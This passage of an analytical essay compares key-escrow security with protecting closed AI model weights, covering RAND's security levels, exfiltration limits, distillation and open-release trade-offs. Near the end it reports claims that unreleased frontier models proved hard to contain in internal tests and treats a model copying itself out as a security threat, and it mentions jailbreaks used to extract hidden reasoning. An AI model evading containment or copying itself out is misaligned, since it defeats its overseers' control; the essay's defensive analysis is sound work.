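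The thieves could have reached many more victims than they did. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft slammed over security flaws that led to Chinese attack on Exchange*, the key, combined with a second flaw in Microsoft's email service, could have opened any account in the world. The group seems to have chosen to limit its targets.

The theft also complicates the view that a stolen signing key does less damage than a stolen escrow key. Abelson and colleagues were considering a certification authority. A thief with its signing key can impersonate Ben in future conversations but can't read his past ones. Microsoft's customers, however, kept years of old mail on its servers, where anyone with a valid token could read it. The harm from a stolen signing key therefore depends on what other systems allow its holder to do.

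The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated the theft, concluded that it was preventable. *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (Schneier, 2024) quotes the board's finding that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul", given how many customers trusted the company with their data. The board's conclusion implies that better practice would have worked, which favours central stores, but Microsoft made what the board called a cascade of avoidable errors despite having strong commercial reasons to protect the key and more money and expertise than almost any escrow agent would have.

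### Secrets that companies have kept

Some companies have protected valuable keys for a long time. Phone makers sign each software update, and a phone will install only an update with a valid signature. Someone who stole the signing key could write malicious software that millions of phones would accept as genuine. Apple has signed iPhone software for well over a decade, and no theft of that key has become public. Other companies have protected their keys less well. Abelson and colleagues note that the well-known malware Stuxnet and Duqu 2 relied on signing keys issued to legitimate companies.

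Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, based a 2018 proposal on the more favorable part of this record. His scheme, CLEAR, would let police unlock phones they had already seized. Each phone would encrypt its own passcode with the manufacturer's public key and store the result. Police with a warrant would read the encrypted passcode off the phone and send it to the manufacturer, which would decrypt it with a private key kept in a guarded vault and send back the passcode. Unlocking the phone this way would permanently disable it for normal use, so nobody could secretly unlock a phone and return it to its owner. Ozzie argued that manufacturers already protected their update keys, whose theft would be disastrous, and could protect one more key the same way.

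CLEAR avoids several of Clipper's problems. It does not work on calls or messages in transit, and a thief who stole the manufacturer's private key would still need to obtain each phone. That makes mass surveillance much harder, although a border guard or burglar with a stolen key could still do a lot of harm.

Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze, Dan Boneh, Susan Landau and Ronald Rivest replied in the online magazine Ars Technica that May. All but Boneh had co-written "Keys Under Doormats". They objected that an update key and an unlocking key are used very differently. A manufacturer signs updates fairly rarely and on its own schedule, whereas police would want phones unlocked every day, with requests coming from a great many agencies.

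A key is harder to protect when it is used often. If a company needs a key only occasionally, it can keep it offline and require several senior people to be present whenever anyone uses it. Daily use requires more staff, working in shifts, and equipment that is always ready. It also makes misuse harder to spot. If a company signs 20 updates a year, a twenty-first signature ought to stand out. If the same company answers 100 unlocking requests a day, or 36,500 a year, one improper request could easily pass unnoticed, especially if it comes with a convincing fake warrant.

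The argument that frequent use makes a key less safe is stronger for misuse than for theft. A company can keep a key inside a tamper-resistant device that decrypts passcodes but never reveals the key. A forged request would then expose only one phone's passcode, and a daily limit on requests would cap the damage a dishonest employee could do. Frequent use still gives intruders more chances to break into the equipment, but it doesn't make theft of the key inevitable. The RSA and Microsoft cases don't settle the question, because nobody has shown that frequent use caused either company to lose its secrets.

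### What a list of breaches can prove

A list of breaches can't show that secrets always get out, because it includes only the ones that did. Security professionals sometimes draw that conclusion from cases like these anyway. In SecurityWeek's *Encryption Backdoors*, for example, Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo says that "secret access points never stay secret".

Calculating a break-in rate from this list also requires knowing how many similar stores existed. Suppose intruders got into seven stores over thirty years. That would be about a third of the stores if there were 20 in all, or about one in 290 if there were 2,000. Nobody has counted the wiretap systems, target lists and key vaults that the world's companies and governments run, but there are certainly far more than 20.

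Successful defences are also much less visible than failures. In 2024 T-Mobile's security staff found the Salt Typhoon hackers in the company's network after months of searching. Its security chief and three colleagues went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the compromised system's cable. The early discovery largely spared the company a wider breach, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). The story came out only in August 2026. Nextgov/FCW had listed T-Mobile among the hackers' victims in December 2024, so anyone counting breaches at the time would have recorded a fairly successful defence as a failure.

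The list also errs in the opposite direction, because some thefts are never discovered. The Greek wiretaps might have gone on much longer if a few text messages had been delivered, and Nextgov/FCW reports that many of the systems Salt Typhoon entered did not keep proper logs. The list therefore omits the most successful thefts as well as most of the stores that stayed safe, and there is no good way to tell which omission is larger.

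One piece of evidence in "Keys Under Doormats" avoids part of this problem. The NSA tested telephone switches built to meet the government's wiretap requirements and found security problems in every switch submitted. The tests weren't limited to switches already known to have failed. But finding a security problem doesn't show that anyone broke in, and Abelson and colleagues don't say how many switches the NSA tested or how serious the problems were.

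The cases show that large, well-funded organisations can't be relied on to keep such secrets, and that each kind of attacker in the cryptographers' argument exists, including the corrupt insider and the foreign spy. But a government can't use them to estimate how likely a particular store is to fail. For escrow, the yearly risk would have to be very low, because the keys must stay safe for so long. A store with a 1% chance of theft each year has an 18% chance of at least one theft over twenty years. Reducing that 18% to 1% would require a yearly risk of about one in 2,000, and nobody could confirm a risk that small from the handful of breaches that have become public.

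## Does the argument carry over from keys to model weights?

The argument carries over only in part. An AI provider, like an escrow agent, holds something that thieves and spies want, has to keep it ready for use, and must trust the staff who handle it. But the cryptographers' remedy was to have no escrowed keys, which would have left a thief with nothing to steal. Publishing the weights, the usual remedy for closed models, would instead make them available to everyone, including thieves and spies.

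| | Escrowed keys | Closed model weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the store holds | Short numbers that decrypt other people's data | A very large file that makes up the provider's own product |
| How often anyone uses it | When police make a request | For every customer request, day and night |
| How many machines hold it | A vault or a few computers, and briefly a police computer | Many servers, often in several data centres |
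| What a thief gains | Customers' messages, including old recordings | A working copy of the model, whose safeguards the thief can remove |
| What else a thief needs | The encrypted messages | Enough specialised chips to run the model |
| Who suffers | The people whose data the keys open | The provider, and anyone the thief uses the model against |
| Whether the holder can undo the loss | Partly, because new keys protect future messages | No, although newer models overtake the stolen one |
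| Why the store exists | The state demands it | The provider's business depends on it |
| What the alternative does | Destroying the keys destroys the secret | Publishing the weights gives the secret to everyone |

### Never offline

If an escrow agent can make the police wait, it can keep its keys in a vault with no network connection. A provider can't do this with a model it is selling, because its chips need the weights to answer each request. The US research organisation RAND (2024), which studied how to protect weights, treats this as a basic limit on how far a company can isolate a commercial model.

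The weights also have to be in many places. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on disguising weights in a chip's memory, companies run models on rented chips, in data centres they share with others, and at sites far apart. A thief needs to succeed at only one of these places. Splitting the secret gave Clipper's keys some protection, but it helps less with weights. A provider can divide a model among several chips, but the chips that answer a request must together hold all of it.

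*CloakLM* adds that the weights stay the same over millions of requests, whereas a session key lasts only one call. A provider can't change its weights every night as a precaution, because that would mean training a different model.

Although model weights are in constant use, RAND points out that most people and programs that work with a model never need to read the whole file. A provider can therefore build interfaces that run the model but resist copying, much as a tamper-resistant device can decrypt a passcode without revealing the key.

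### Large, demanding and soon out of date

In other respects weights are easier to protect than keys, partly because they are far bigger. A dishonest clerk could copy a key onto a scrap of paper. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. At two bytes each, that many weights would fill 5.6 terabytes, as much as 175 billion 32-byte keys. Sending 5.6 terabytes takes more than 12 hours at one gigabit per second and about 52 days at ten megabits per second.

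*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security rules for AI developers, makes use of this. It puts the machines that hold the weights in isolated networks, each inside a single building, and limits how much data can leave. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media. These limits would slow a remote hacker but would do less against an insider who can carry a disk out of the building, since 5.6 terabytes fits on one large hard drive.

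A thief also has to run the model, which RAND says requires only computing power and the architecture, the layout of calculations that the weights fit into. The architecture is much harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to work it out from them. Stealing the weights also avoids nearly all the expense of training, since RAND estimated that running a model costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of text), while training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

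The equipment is a bigger obstacle than the running cost. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, so someone with a laptop could not run it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that mainly well-resourced groups could misuse the largest open-weight models. That is somewhat reassuring about publishing weights but much less so about theft, because the groups with the resources to run a stolen model are also the most likely to be able to steal it.

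Weights also go out of date. Commey reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models did as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its tests the year before, the gap was six to ten months. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a rival who stole weights could wipe out years of technological advantage. The institute's figures suggest that for models already on sale, the loss would be months, at least in cybersecurity. It could be greater for a model that a company has not released.

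A model that matters for only a short time doesn't need guarding for as long as an escrowed key does. If the chance of theft is 1% each year, the risk is 2% over two years and 18% over twenty.

Muffett takes this point much further in *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*. AT&T tried for about twenty years to restrict the source code of its Unix operating system, but universities copied it anyway. Linux, which anyone could use freely, then made the secret worthless. Muffett expects the same to happen with weights. He notes that less than two years after the first leak of a big company's model, hobbyists were running models with 671 billion weights on $1,500 computers.

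The history suggests that a secret of this kind loses its commercial value. But nobody could use Unix source code to design a virus, so little harm followed when it became widely available. A model that can find flaws in hospital software can still find them a year later, unless the hospital has fixed them. Over time, a thief loses only the advantage over other people, because they become able to do the same damage.

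### Who suffers from a theft

A thief who steals escrowed keys harms the escrow agent's own customers. But a hospital clerk who uses an AI model to summarise letters may notice nothing if a thief steals the model's weights, because the service keeps running and the weights do not contain the letters. The theft harms the provider, which loses its investment, and anyone the thief attacks with the model, including people who have never used it.

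Weights therefore don't fit the definition of a concentrated target well, because stealing them need not harm the people who depend on them. The provider's conversation records and its controls over what the model tells customers fit much better. The risks they create should be classed with insider abuse rather than weight theft, and a customer who runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids them.

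A thief who copies the weights also gets less than the provider has, because the weights don't come with the training data, staff or computing power needed to build the next model. Anyone can fine-tune a downloaded model, which means training it a little further on new examples, so the blog essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* goes slightly too far in saying that people who download a model can use it but can't improve on it.

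Neither kind of loss is fully reversible, and neither is publishing weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month from one website in 2026, and that people have altered thousands of open-weight models specifically to disable their safeguards.

### Destroying a secret and publishing it

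Abelson and colleagues could argue for abolishing escrow because only the government wanted the stored keys, and users had no need of them. If a phone loses the key to a call, it detects the loss immediately and negotiates a new key. Callers hardly ever want to recover an old session key, and the 1997 report found "basically no business model" for helping them do so.

Model weights differ from escrowed keys because the model can't run without them. Deleting the weights would be the equivalent of abolishing escrow. It would end the risk of theft, but it would also end the service, and neither side in the dispute over open weights proposes it. Publishing the weights is more like an escrow agent posting all its keys online, where thieves could download them without breaking in.

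The main flaw in the comparison is that the cryptographers could remove the danger of theft completely by not escrowing keys, which took nothing away from ordinary users. The developer of a dangerous model must either keep the weights secret, and risk their theft, or release them to everyone.

Supporters of open weights can accept this and still argue that the model isn't very dangerous, that thieves will get something similar anyway, or that honest people will gain more from it than criminals. These may be good arguments, but they don't come from the escrow debate, where nobody claimed that the public would be safer if everyone had everyone else's keys.

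Escrowed keys and closed weights are also held for different reasons. A government can end escrow by dropping its demand, whereas no law makes a provider keep its weights secret. Commey points out that a company earns money from controlled access whether or not the secrecy protects anyone, so it may restrict a model more than is good for society. A company may also release a model too freely, to win users or undercut a competitor, when other people are the ones harmed by any misuse. A provider's decision to close or publish its weights is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous they are.

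### A worked comparison

A simple calculation shows how much the missing option matters. All the numbers are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary. Let:

- *H* be the harm if anyone can run the model
- *p* be the chance that someone steals the weights while they still matter
- *s* be the share of *H* that one thief causes
- *m* be the share of *H* that gets through the provider's service, because its safeguards sometimes fail
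- *C* be the other harms of concentration, such as insider abuse and loss of service
- *B* be the protective benefits of release, such as better tools for defenders.

Keeping the model closed costs *psH* + *mH* + *C*. Releasing it costs *H* − *B*. Release is therefore the better choice when:

*B* + *C* > (1 − *ps* − *m*) × *H*

Suppose that *p* is 0.3, *s* is 0.5 and *m* is 0.1. For a dangerous model with *H* = 100, theft adds an expected 15 units of harm and misuse of the service adds 10, so the expected loss from staying closed is 25 + *C*. The expected net loss from release is 100 − *B*, so release is better only if *B* + *C* is more than 75. For a much less dangerous model with *H* = 10, release is better if *B* + *C* is more than 7.5.

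| Invented case | *H* | Cost of staying closed | Release wins if *B* + *C* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 100 | 25 + *C* | 75 |
| Theft is certain (*p* = 1) | 100 | 60 + *C* | 40 |
| One thief does as much harm as everyone together (*s* = 1) | 100 | 40 + *C* | 60 |
| Half the harm gets through the service (*m* = 0.5) | 100 | 65 + *C* | 35 |
| Less dangerous model | 10 | 2.5 + *C* | 7.5 |

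Even if a provider's weights are certain to be stolen, it may still be better to keep them closed for now than to release them, as long as one thief would do less harm with them than everyone together would.

The same calculation gives a different result for escrow. Let *H* be the harm if anyone could use the escrowed keys, and keep the other starting values. The net harm of holding the keys is then 25 + *C*, minus their value to the police. Destroying them does no harm except the loss of that value. The whole risk of theft therefore counts against escrow, and its supporters have to show that the benefit to the police is greater. For model weights, the risk of theft has to be compared with the larger harm of giving the model to everyone.

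The last row of the table may matter most in practice. *C* depends on how many people rely on the provider, and a fairly harmless model can have many customers. If a model drafts letters and summarises records, *H* may be small even though an outage would disrupt thousands of offices. The case for releasing the weights is then strong, and even Anthropic welcomes open weights for models without dangerous capabilities.

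### Why a secret theft may be worse

There are several reasons why *s* could be higher than well below 1, even though one thief might seem certain to do less harm than the whole world.

When a developer publishes a model, everyone knows attackers have it. Software companies can run it against their own products and fix what it finds. If a spy agency secretly copies a closed model's weights, nobody gets that warning, and the agency can use the model for months against targets that have taken no special precautions.

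The thief would also probably be more capable than an average user, since anyone able to break into a leading AI company probably has skilled staff and plenty of chips. If only a few organisations can run the largest models, one of them accounts for a sizeable part of *H*.

Finally, the thief may pass the weights on. If they end up on the public internet, *s* rises to about 1, although defenders can then download them too.

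In principle, *s* could exceed 1 if one hidden attacker did more damage than all the known ones. With the other starting values unchanged, it would have to reach 3 before release came out ahead without any contribution from *B* or *C*. Secrecy alone seems unlikely to have that large an effect. But for a model used mainly for espionage, secrecy may account for most of its value.

### Where the two sides disagree

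Much of the disagreement is about *H*. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* argues that a provider can cut off only its own customers, and that the people it fears were never customers. The article adds that two million open models are already available on the website Hugging Face. That number means little, because almost all of those models are far weaker than the best closed ones, but the underlying point is still sound. *H* should count only the harm that publishing a model adds, which is small if criminals can already download something just as good.

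Commey considers the extreme case in which a hostile state already has an equivalent model. Keeping another model closed then does not weaken that state and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Keeping it closed is worthwhile only if this prevents enough misuse by other people to outweigh the possible loss to defenders.

Bengio and colleagues point out that counting only the added harm can hide a growing total, because each release may look acceptable beside the one before. A reviewer who looked at releases one at a time might approve ten that each add 10 units of harm, even though together they do as much harm as one that adds 100.

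Estimates of *m* also vary widely. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) modelled the yearly cost of cyberattacks carried out with a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Their central figures are $135.8 billion if the model's weights are open, $67.9 billion if the provider offers it to the general public, $39.3 billion if the provider adds safety filters, and $0.32 billion if only vetted customers can use it. Dividing the last three figures by the first gives values of *m* of 0.5, 0.29 and 0.002. They chose the inputs to illustrate their method, so these values are not measurements. The values also include some leakage, which the worked example counts under *p*.

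A single value of *m* doesn't show who gets through. In the same model, vetting admits about 1% of unskilled criminals but nearly all state agencies, because a state can pose as an honest customer. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, defends imperfect safeguards by comparing them to a locked gun cabinet, which won't stop everyone but is better than leaving the pistol on the table. This argument is persuasive for opportunistic criminals but much less so for state agencies.

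*B* is the hardest term to estimate. Microsoft's open letter says that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks. Amodei thinks attackers may gain more, especially in biology. *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives a reason to value a delay. Closed models have stayed about six months ahead of open ones, and if the closed ones are trustworthy, the people running them can use that time to find dangers and warn everyone else.

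Whether a delay helps depends on whom it delays. In Commey's illustrative figures, a well-funded attacker who can't get a closed model takes 1.05 years on average to obtain a good substitute, by theft, distillation or some other route. An ordinary defender takes 1.43 years. After one year, the attacker has a 61% chance of having a substitute and the defender 50%. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it at the start would have helped the defender more, because the defender was less likely to have a substitute by then. But it would have helped casual criminals most, because they have almost no other way to get such a model.

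Commey also compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, a head start for defenders in 31%, closed access in 18%, and open release with minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages depend on which assumptions Commey allowed, so they aren't probabilities. Closed access came out best in 8% of combinations with a narrower range of assumptions and 32% with a wider one.

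### A head start for defenders

A provider can also give a model to selected defenders first and publish the weights later. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses game theory to examine a version of this in which attackers stay one generation behind. The delay matters in that analysis because attackers can turn a newly found flaw into a working attack faster than defenders can ship a repair.

The length of the head start is a poor guide to its value. Suppose the chosen defenders need about five months on average to put their protections in place, and attackers need about a year to get an equivalent model. By Commey's formula, a one-year head start then gives defenders about a 70% chance of being ready before attackers have either the model or an equivalent. If defenders need two years and attackers only three months, the chance falls to 11%, and a longer head start hardly improves it. Attackers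 can also shorten their wait by stealing the weights, so a provider that plans to publish them still has to guard them until it does.

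## How well are model weights protected from theft?

Leading AI companies can probably keep their weights from amateurs and most criminals, but not from a powerful state that makes the theft a priority. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet stop such a state. Anthropic, whose written safety plans scored highest in an outside review, still doesn't promise to stop one. Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a closed model's weights, but this is much weaker evidence about spy agencies than about criminals, because spy agencies would have good reason to keep a success quiet.

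### Who would want them

A rival company or government could use stolen weights to avoid the cost of training. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, notes that the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme reportedly cost about a billion dollars, and expects training runs to cost more than that soon. A state could then spend a billion dollars on stealing a model and still save money. It would rarely need to spend that much, because states reuse their hacking tools, which RAND points out makes each further operation cost far less than the first.

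Other thieves would mainly want to run the model without its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the abilities that the company thinks would make this most dangerous. One is helping people with an undergraduate science education to make chemical or biological weapons. Another is replacing one of the few hundred specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to design a new weapon of this kind. A third is doing the work of large research teams, including teams that build AI. A thief would need many chips to exploit the third ability, so it matters most when the thief is a state. A small group could use the first ability to do serious harm by running a single copy of the model.

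### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND's 2024 report, introduced the scale that companies and governments now use to discuss weight security. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways of stealing weights and estimated which attackers could use each one. They defined five security levels by the strongest attacker a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
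|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random | Access logs and more than a password to log in |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, in guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Tightly controlled access and two independent layers of security |
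| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state agencies, which can mount more than 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data and four layers |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Storage with no outside network connection, and eight layers |

Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. RAND wrote that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from national security agencies. The first draft of a detailed standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026.

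RAND's upper security levels are based on informed guesses. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the most capable states. Nobody has run an experiment that would settle this, and most of the relevant experience is secret.

### How the defences work

The simplest defence is to keep fewer copies. RAND treats gathering the weights onto a few monitored systems as a precondition for many other protections, because a company can't guard a copy it has lost track of. But the speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that AI developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops.

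Companies can also reduce the number of people with access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The disagreement matters less if staff can run and study a model through an interface that resists copying, and if moving the weights requires approval from several people.

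Encryption protects weights on a disk, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. *Confidential computing* reduces this exposure by keeping the weights encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the hardware, which receives the key only after proving that it is running approved software. Someone who controls the rest of the machine sees scrambled data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw this as the next big step, though in mid-2024 RAND judged it not ready for commercial use. It was still unfinished two years later, when the experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked it fourth among the field's most important priorities and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

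Encrypting the weights raises a problem from the escrow debate, because the company must then protect the key as well. The key may be only 32 bytes long, even for a terabyte of weights. A spare key would help if the original were lost, but it would also give thieves a second target. RAND's SL5 requirements rule out any system for retrieving lost keys, and so effectively rule out key escrow for an AI company's own weights.

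Limits on outgoing data take advantage of the size of the file. Suppose that a model has a trillion weights, stored at one byte each. They fill one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. If the hardware lets only one gigabyte an hour leave the data centre, the whole file takes:

1,000 gigabytes ÷ 1 gigabyte per hour = 1,000 hours, or about 42 days

A Clipper unit key was 80 bits long, or ten bytes. At the same speed, transferring one would have taken less than 40 millionths of a second. 100 million keys could have been transferred within an hour, so a speed limit would have been useless for protecting them.

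The 42 days help only if someone notices the leak in time. The Salt Typhoon hackers stayed inside phone networks for years, so a slow transfer could easily finish unless people or software monitor outgoing data.

The limit must also be high enough to let customers' answers through. At roughly four bytes of text per token, one gigabyte an hour is enough for 250 million tokens, or half a million answers of 500 tokens each. That would be ample for a research laboratory but far too little for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. A large provider would have to divide its machines into many groups, each with its own limit, and monitor each group. This may be why output limits caused what RAND called heated debate. Some experts thought companies could impose them with little effect on honest customers, and others thought they would badly damage the service without stopping a thief.

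### What the providers promise

Anthropic, a leading provider, promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had adequate safety and security measures. Its security standard for such models, ASL-3, was meant to protect against attackers such as criminal groups and corporate spies. Version 2.2 narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. The previous wording had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. RAND expects an SL3 system to stop insiders, so ASL-3 seems to fall short of SL3 in at least that respect.

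The 2026 policy keeps ASL-3 as a minimum. Anthropic thinks the industry should have security roughly equal to SL4 for models that could replace rare weapons specialists or automate research, but says it cannot commit to following this recommendation unilaterally. It does promise to do "moonshot" research into stopping the best-resourced attackers.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes Anthropic's argument that a company accepting burdensome restrictions while its competitors did not might fall behind, which would make the world less safe. *responsible scaling policy v3*, a summary of the change, gives RAND's "currently not possible" as a further reason. That reason is weaker than it looks, because RAND was writing about SL5 and Anthropic's recommendation is for SL4. The argument about competitors is better, because if several companies have similar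 models, a thief needs to rob only the least careful of them, and one company's expensive precautions achieve little. The change is still a significant retreat, since outsiders can no longer hold Anthropic to the stronger promise.

Most other providers have promised less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety plans of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. On risk treatment, which includes security against theft, the median was 21%, and a company that adopted the best practices found in the group would have scored 54%.

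These scores rate companies' documents, so they can't show which RAND level a provider has reached. A company that ignored a good policy would still score well, and one with excellent security would score badly if its policy was vague, which may be for the reasonable purpose of keeping details from attackers. More general assessments agree with the scores, though. In early 2025, Brundage expected that the companies' efforts would not stop sophisticated states from stealing extremely powerful systems, and added that some companies did not aim to. In 2026, *AI Security Priorities* described the threat from states as more than any single company could handle.

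### The record of thefts

Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed weight theft as of December 2025, and none appears to have been confirmed in the year since. The people who got into Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in April 2026 reached the running service but did not get the model's weights.

However, by 2024 RAND had counted one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time had permanently leaked. The models came from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both companies had already given copies to outsiders, and in each case someone passed one on. These leaks are therefore poor evidence about break-ins at a company that doesn't share its weights.

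A clean public record is also harder to trust because thefts are hard to discover. Copying a file leaves the original where it was. A company that did discover a theft might prefer not to tell its customers and investors. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

A rough calculation shows how little the silence proves. Suppose someone believes there is a 30% chance that a state has stolen a leading model's weights, and that one such theft in ten would become public within a year. After a year without news, the chance should fall only to about 28%:

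(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 0.28

Criminals are more likely than states to reveal a theft, because they would want to sell the file, publish it or demand a ransom. If eight in ten of their thefts became public, the same lack of reports would reduce a 30% suspicion of theft to about 8%. These percentages are invented, but the contrast with states would hold for most reasonable values. The public record is therefore fairly good evidence that criminals have not taken the weights of the leading closed models, but it is almost no evidence about whether states have.

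### Copying a model through its own service

Companies can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, they send the model a very large number of questions, record the answers and train their own model to produce similar ones.

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said they had used billions of tokens in millions of exchanges with American models since at least late 2024. Moonshot allegedly distilled 18 models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3.

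Anthropic had published its own figures in February. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three of the six companies had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a busy customer.

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that the agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is well short of saying that the government ordered them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. The agencies acknowledge that distillation is a common and often legitimate technique. They object to the scale of the copying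 and to the false accounts and disguised traffic used to carry it out.

A provider loses less through distillation than through theft of its weights. The copier gets an imitation based on a sample of the model's behaviour, rather than the whole model, and still needs chips and engineers to train it. If the service refuses dangerous questions, the sample will contain few dangerous answers, although the agencies say that some copiers used jailbreaks to extract reasoning the provider meant to hide. The provider also has a chance to interrupt the copying because every question passes through its machines, whereas it cannot oversee how a thief uses stolen weights.

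Distillation still weakens the case for expensive weight security, because guards and encrypted chips do nothing to prevent it. The useful answers that customers pay for are also good training material for a rival, so a model can't offer the protection of a good cipher, which hides its key no matter how many encrypted messages an eavesdropper collects.

People disagree about how much a copier gains from distillation. In an April memo covered by Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House accused mainly Chinese groups of distillation and warned that the copies could appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost. Brundage thinks people sometimes exaggerate the effect. He had seen no conclusive proof that DeepSeek distilled its R1 model from OpenAI's o1, and R1 still did worse than OpenAI's best models on various tests.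 If the agencies are right about Kimi K3, though, anyone with enough chips can now use whatever that open-weight model learned from Fable 5.

The agencies suggest that providers secretly give suspected distillers slightly worse answers. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would also get worse answers and have no way to find out. A provider that followed the advice would make its service less trustworthy in order to defend its model.

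### Models that customers have never used

The most valuable weights may belong to unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources in November, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician had used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years. Unreleased models had also caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face.

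Stealing an unreleased model would probably give a thief a longer lead than stealing one already on sale. Defenders would also be at a greater disadvantage, because they could not have tested their systems against a model that only its developer had used.

An unreleased model should be easier to isolate. It has no customers to serve, so a company could keep it on a closed network and allow very little data out. But employees use these models to write software and run experiments, and they will want to connect them to the company's other systems. Each connection is another way the weights could get out.

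The model itself may also be hard to confine. Mills's sources said the strongest models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Stelling and colleagues treat theft and a model copying itself out of the company as parts of one security problem, because many of the same controls have to stop both.

Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. This is better evidence of effort than a written policy, since delays are expensive, but it doesn't show which attackers the extra measures could stop. Some people in the debate Mills describes want future frontier models to stay inside the companies permanently. That would keep the models from ordinary criminals, but the only copies would be in a few buildings, and every major spy agency would want them.

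### Can weights stay secret?

Muffett expects the effort to fail. Besides the Unix source code, he cites attempts to control encryption and to stop people copying music and films. He thinks RAND's advice would suit a staff database or a corporate strategy document but is useless for frontier weights. In his view, companies should publish as widely as they can and stay ahead by innovating faster.

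These comparisons leave out the important fact that a closed model's customers never receive its weights. By contrast, AT&T gave the Unix code to universities and record companies sold copies of songs to the public, so many people held legitimate copies before anyone made an illegitimate one.

Brundage's case for better security relies on this difference, which he thinks can extend to most of the developer's own researchers. He imagines a data centre that weights can't leave without several people's approval. Equipment on every cable would pass only permitted kinds of data, and well-funded testers would regularly try to break in. As precedents, he cites nuclear weapons and the signing keys at the root of the internet's certificate system, both of which their owners have mostly kept safe. Neither is an exact match, because someone would notice a missing warhead, and a root key can stay offline,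 unlike a model on sale.

Brundage also acknowledges that no company could accept a measure that halved its research speed while its competitors carried on as before. He therefore wants governments to help pay for developing better tools that all companies can use.

The two agree more on how long secrecy can last. Brundage doubts that companies can protect most of their algorithmic secrets, the methods for building better models, because an engineer can remember one and pass it on in a sentence or two. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) similarly found that these methods are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that companies generally can't isolate them as they can a file of weights. Rivals who learn the methods can train a comparable model without stealing the weights. Even perfect weight security would therefore only delay them, and Brundage would reserve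 the strictest protection for the few models where a delay is worth the expense.

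## What can an insider at an AI provider do?

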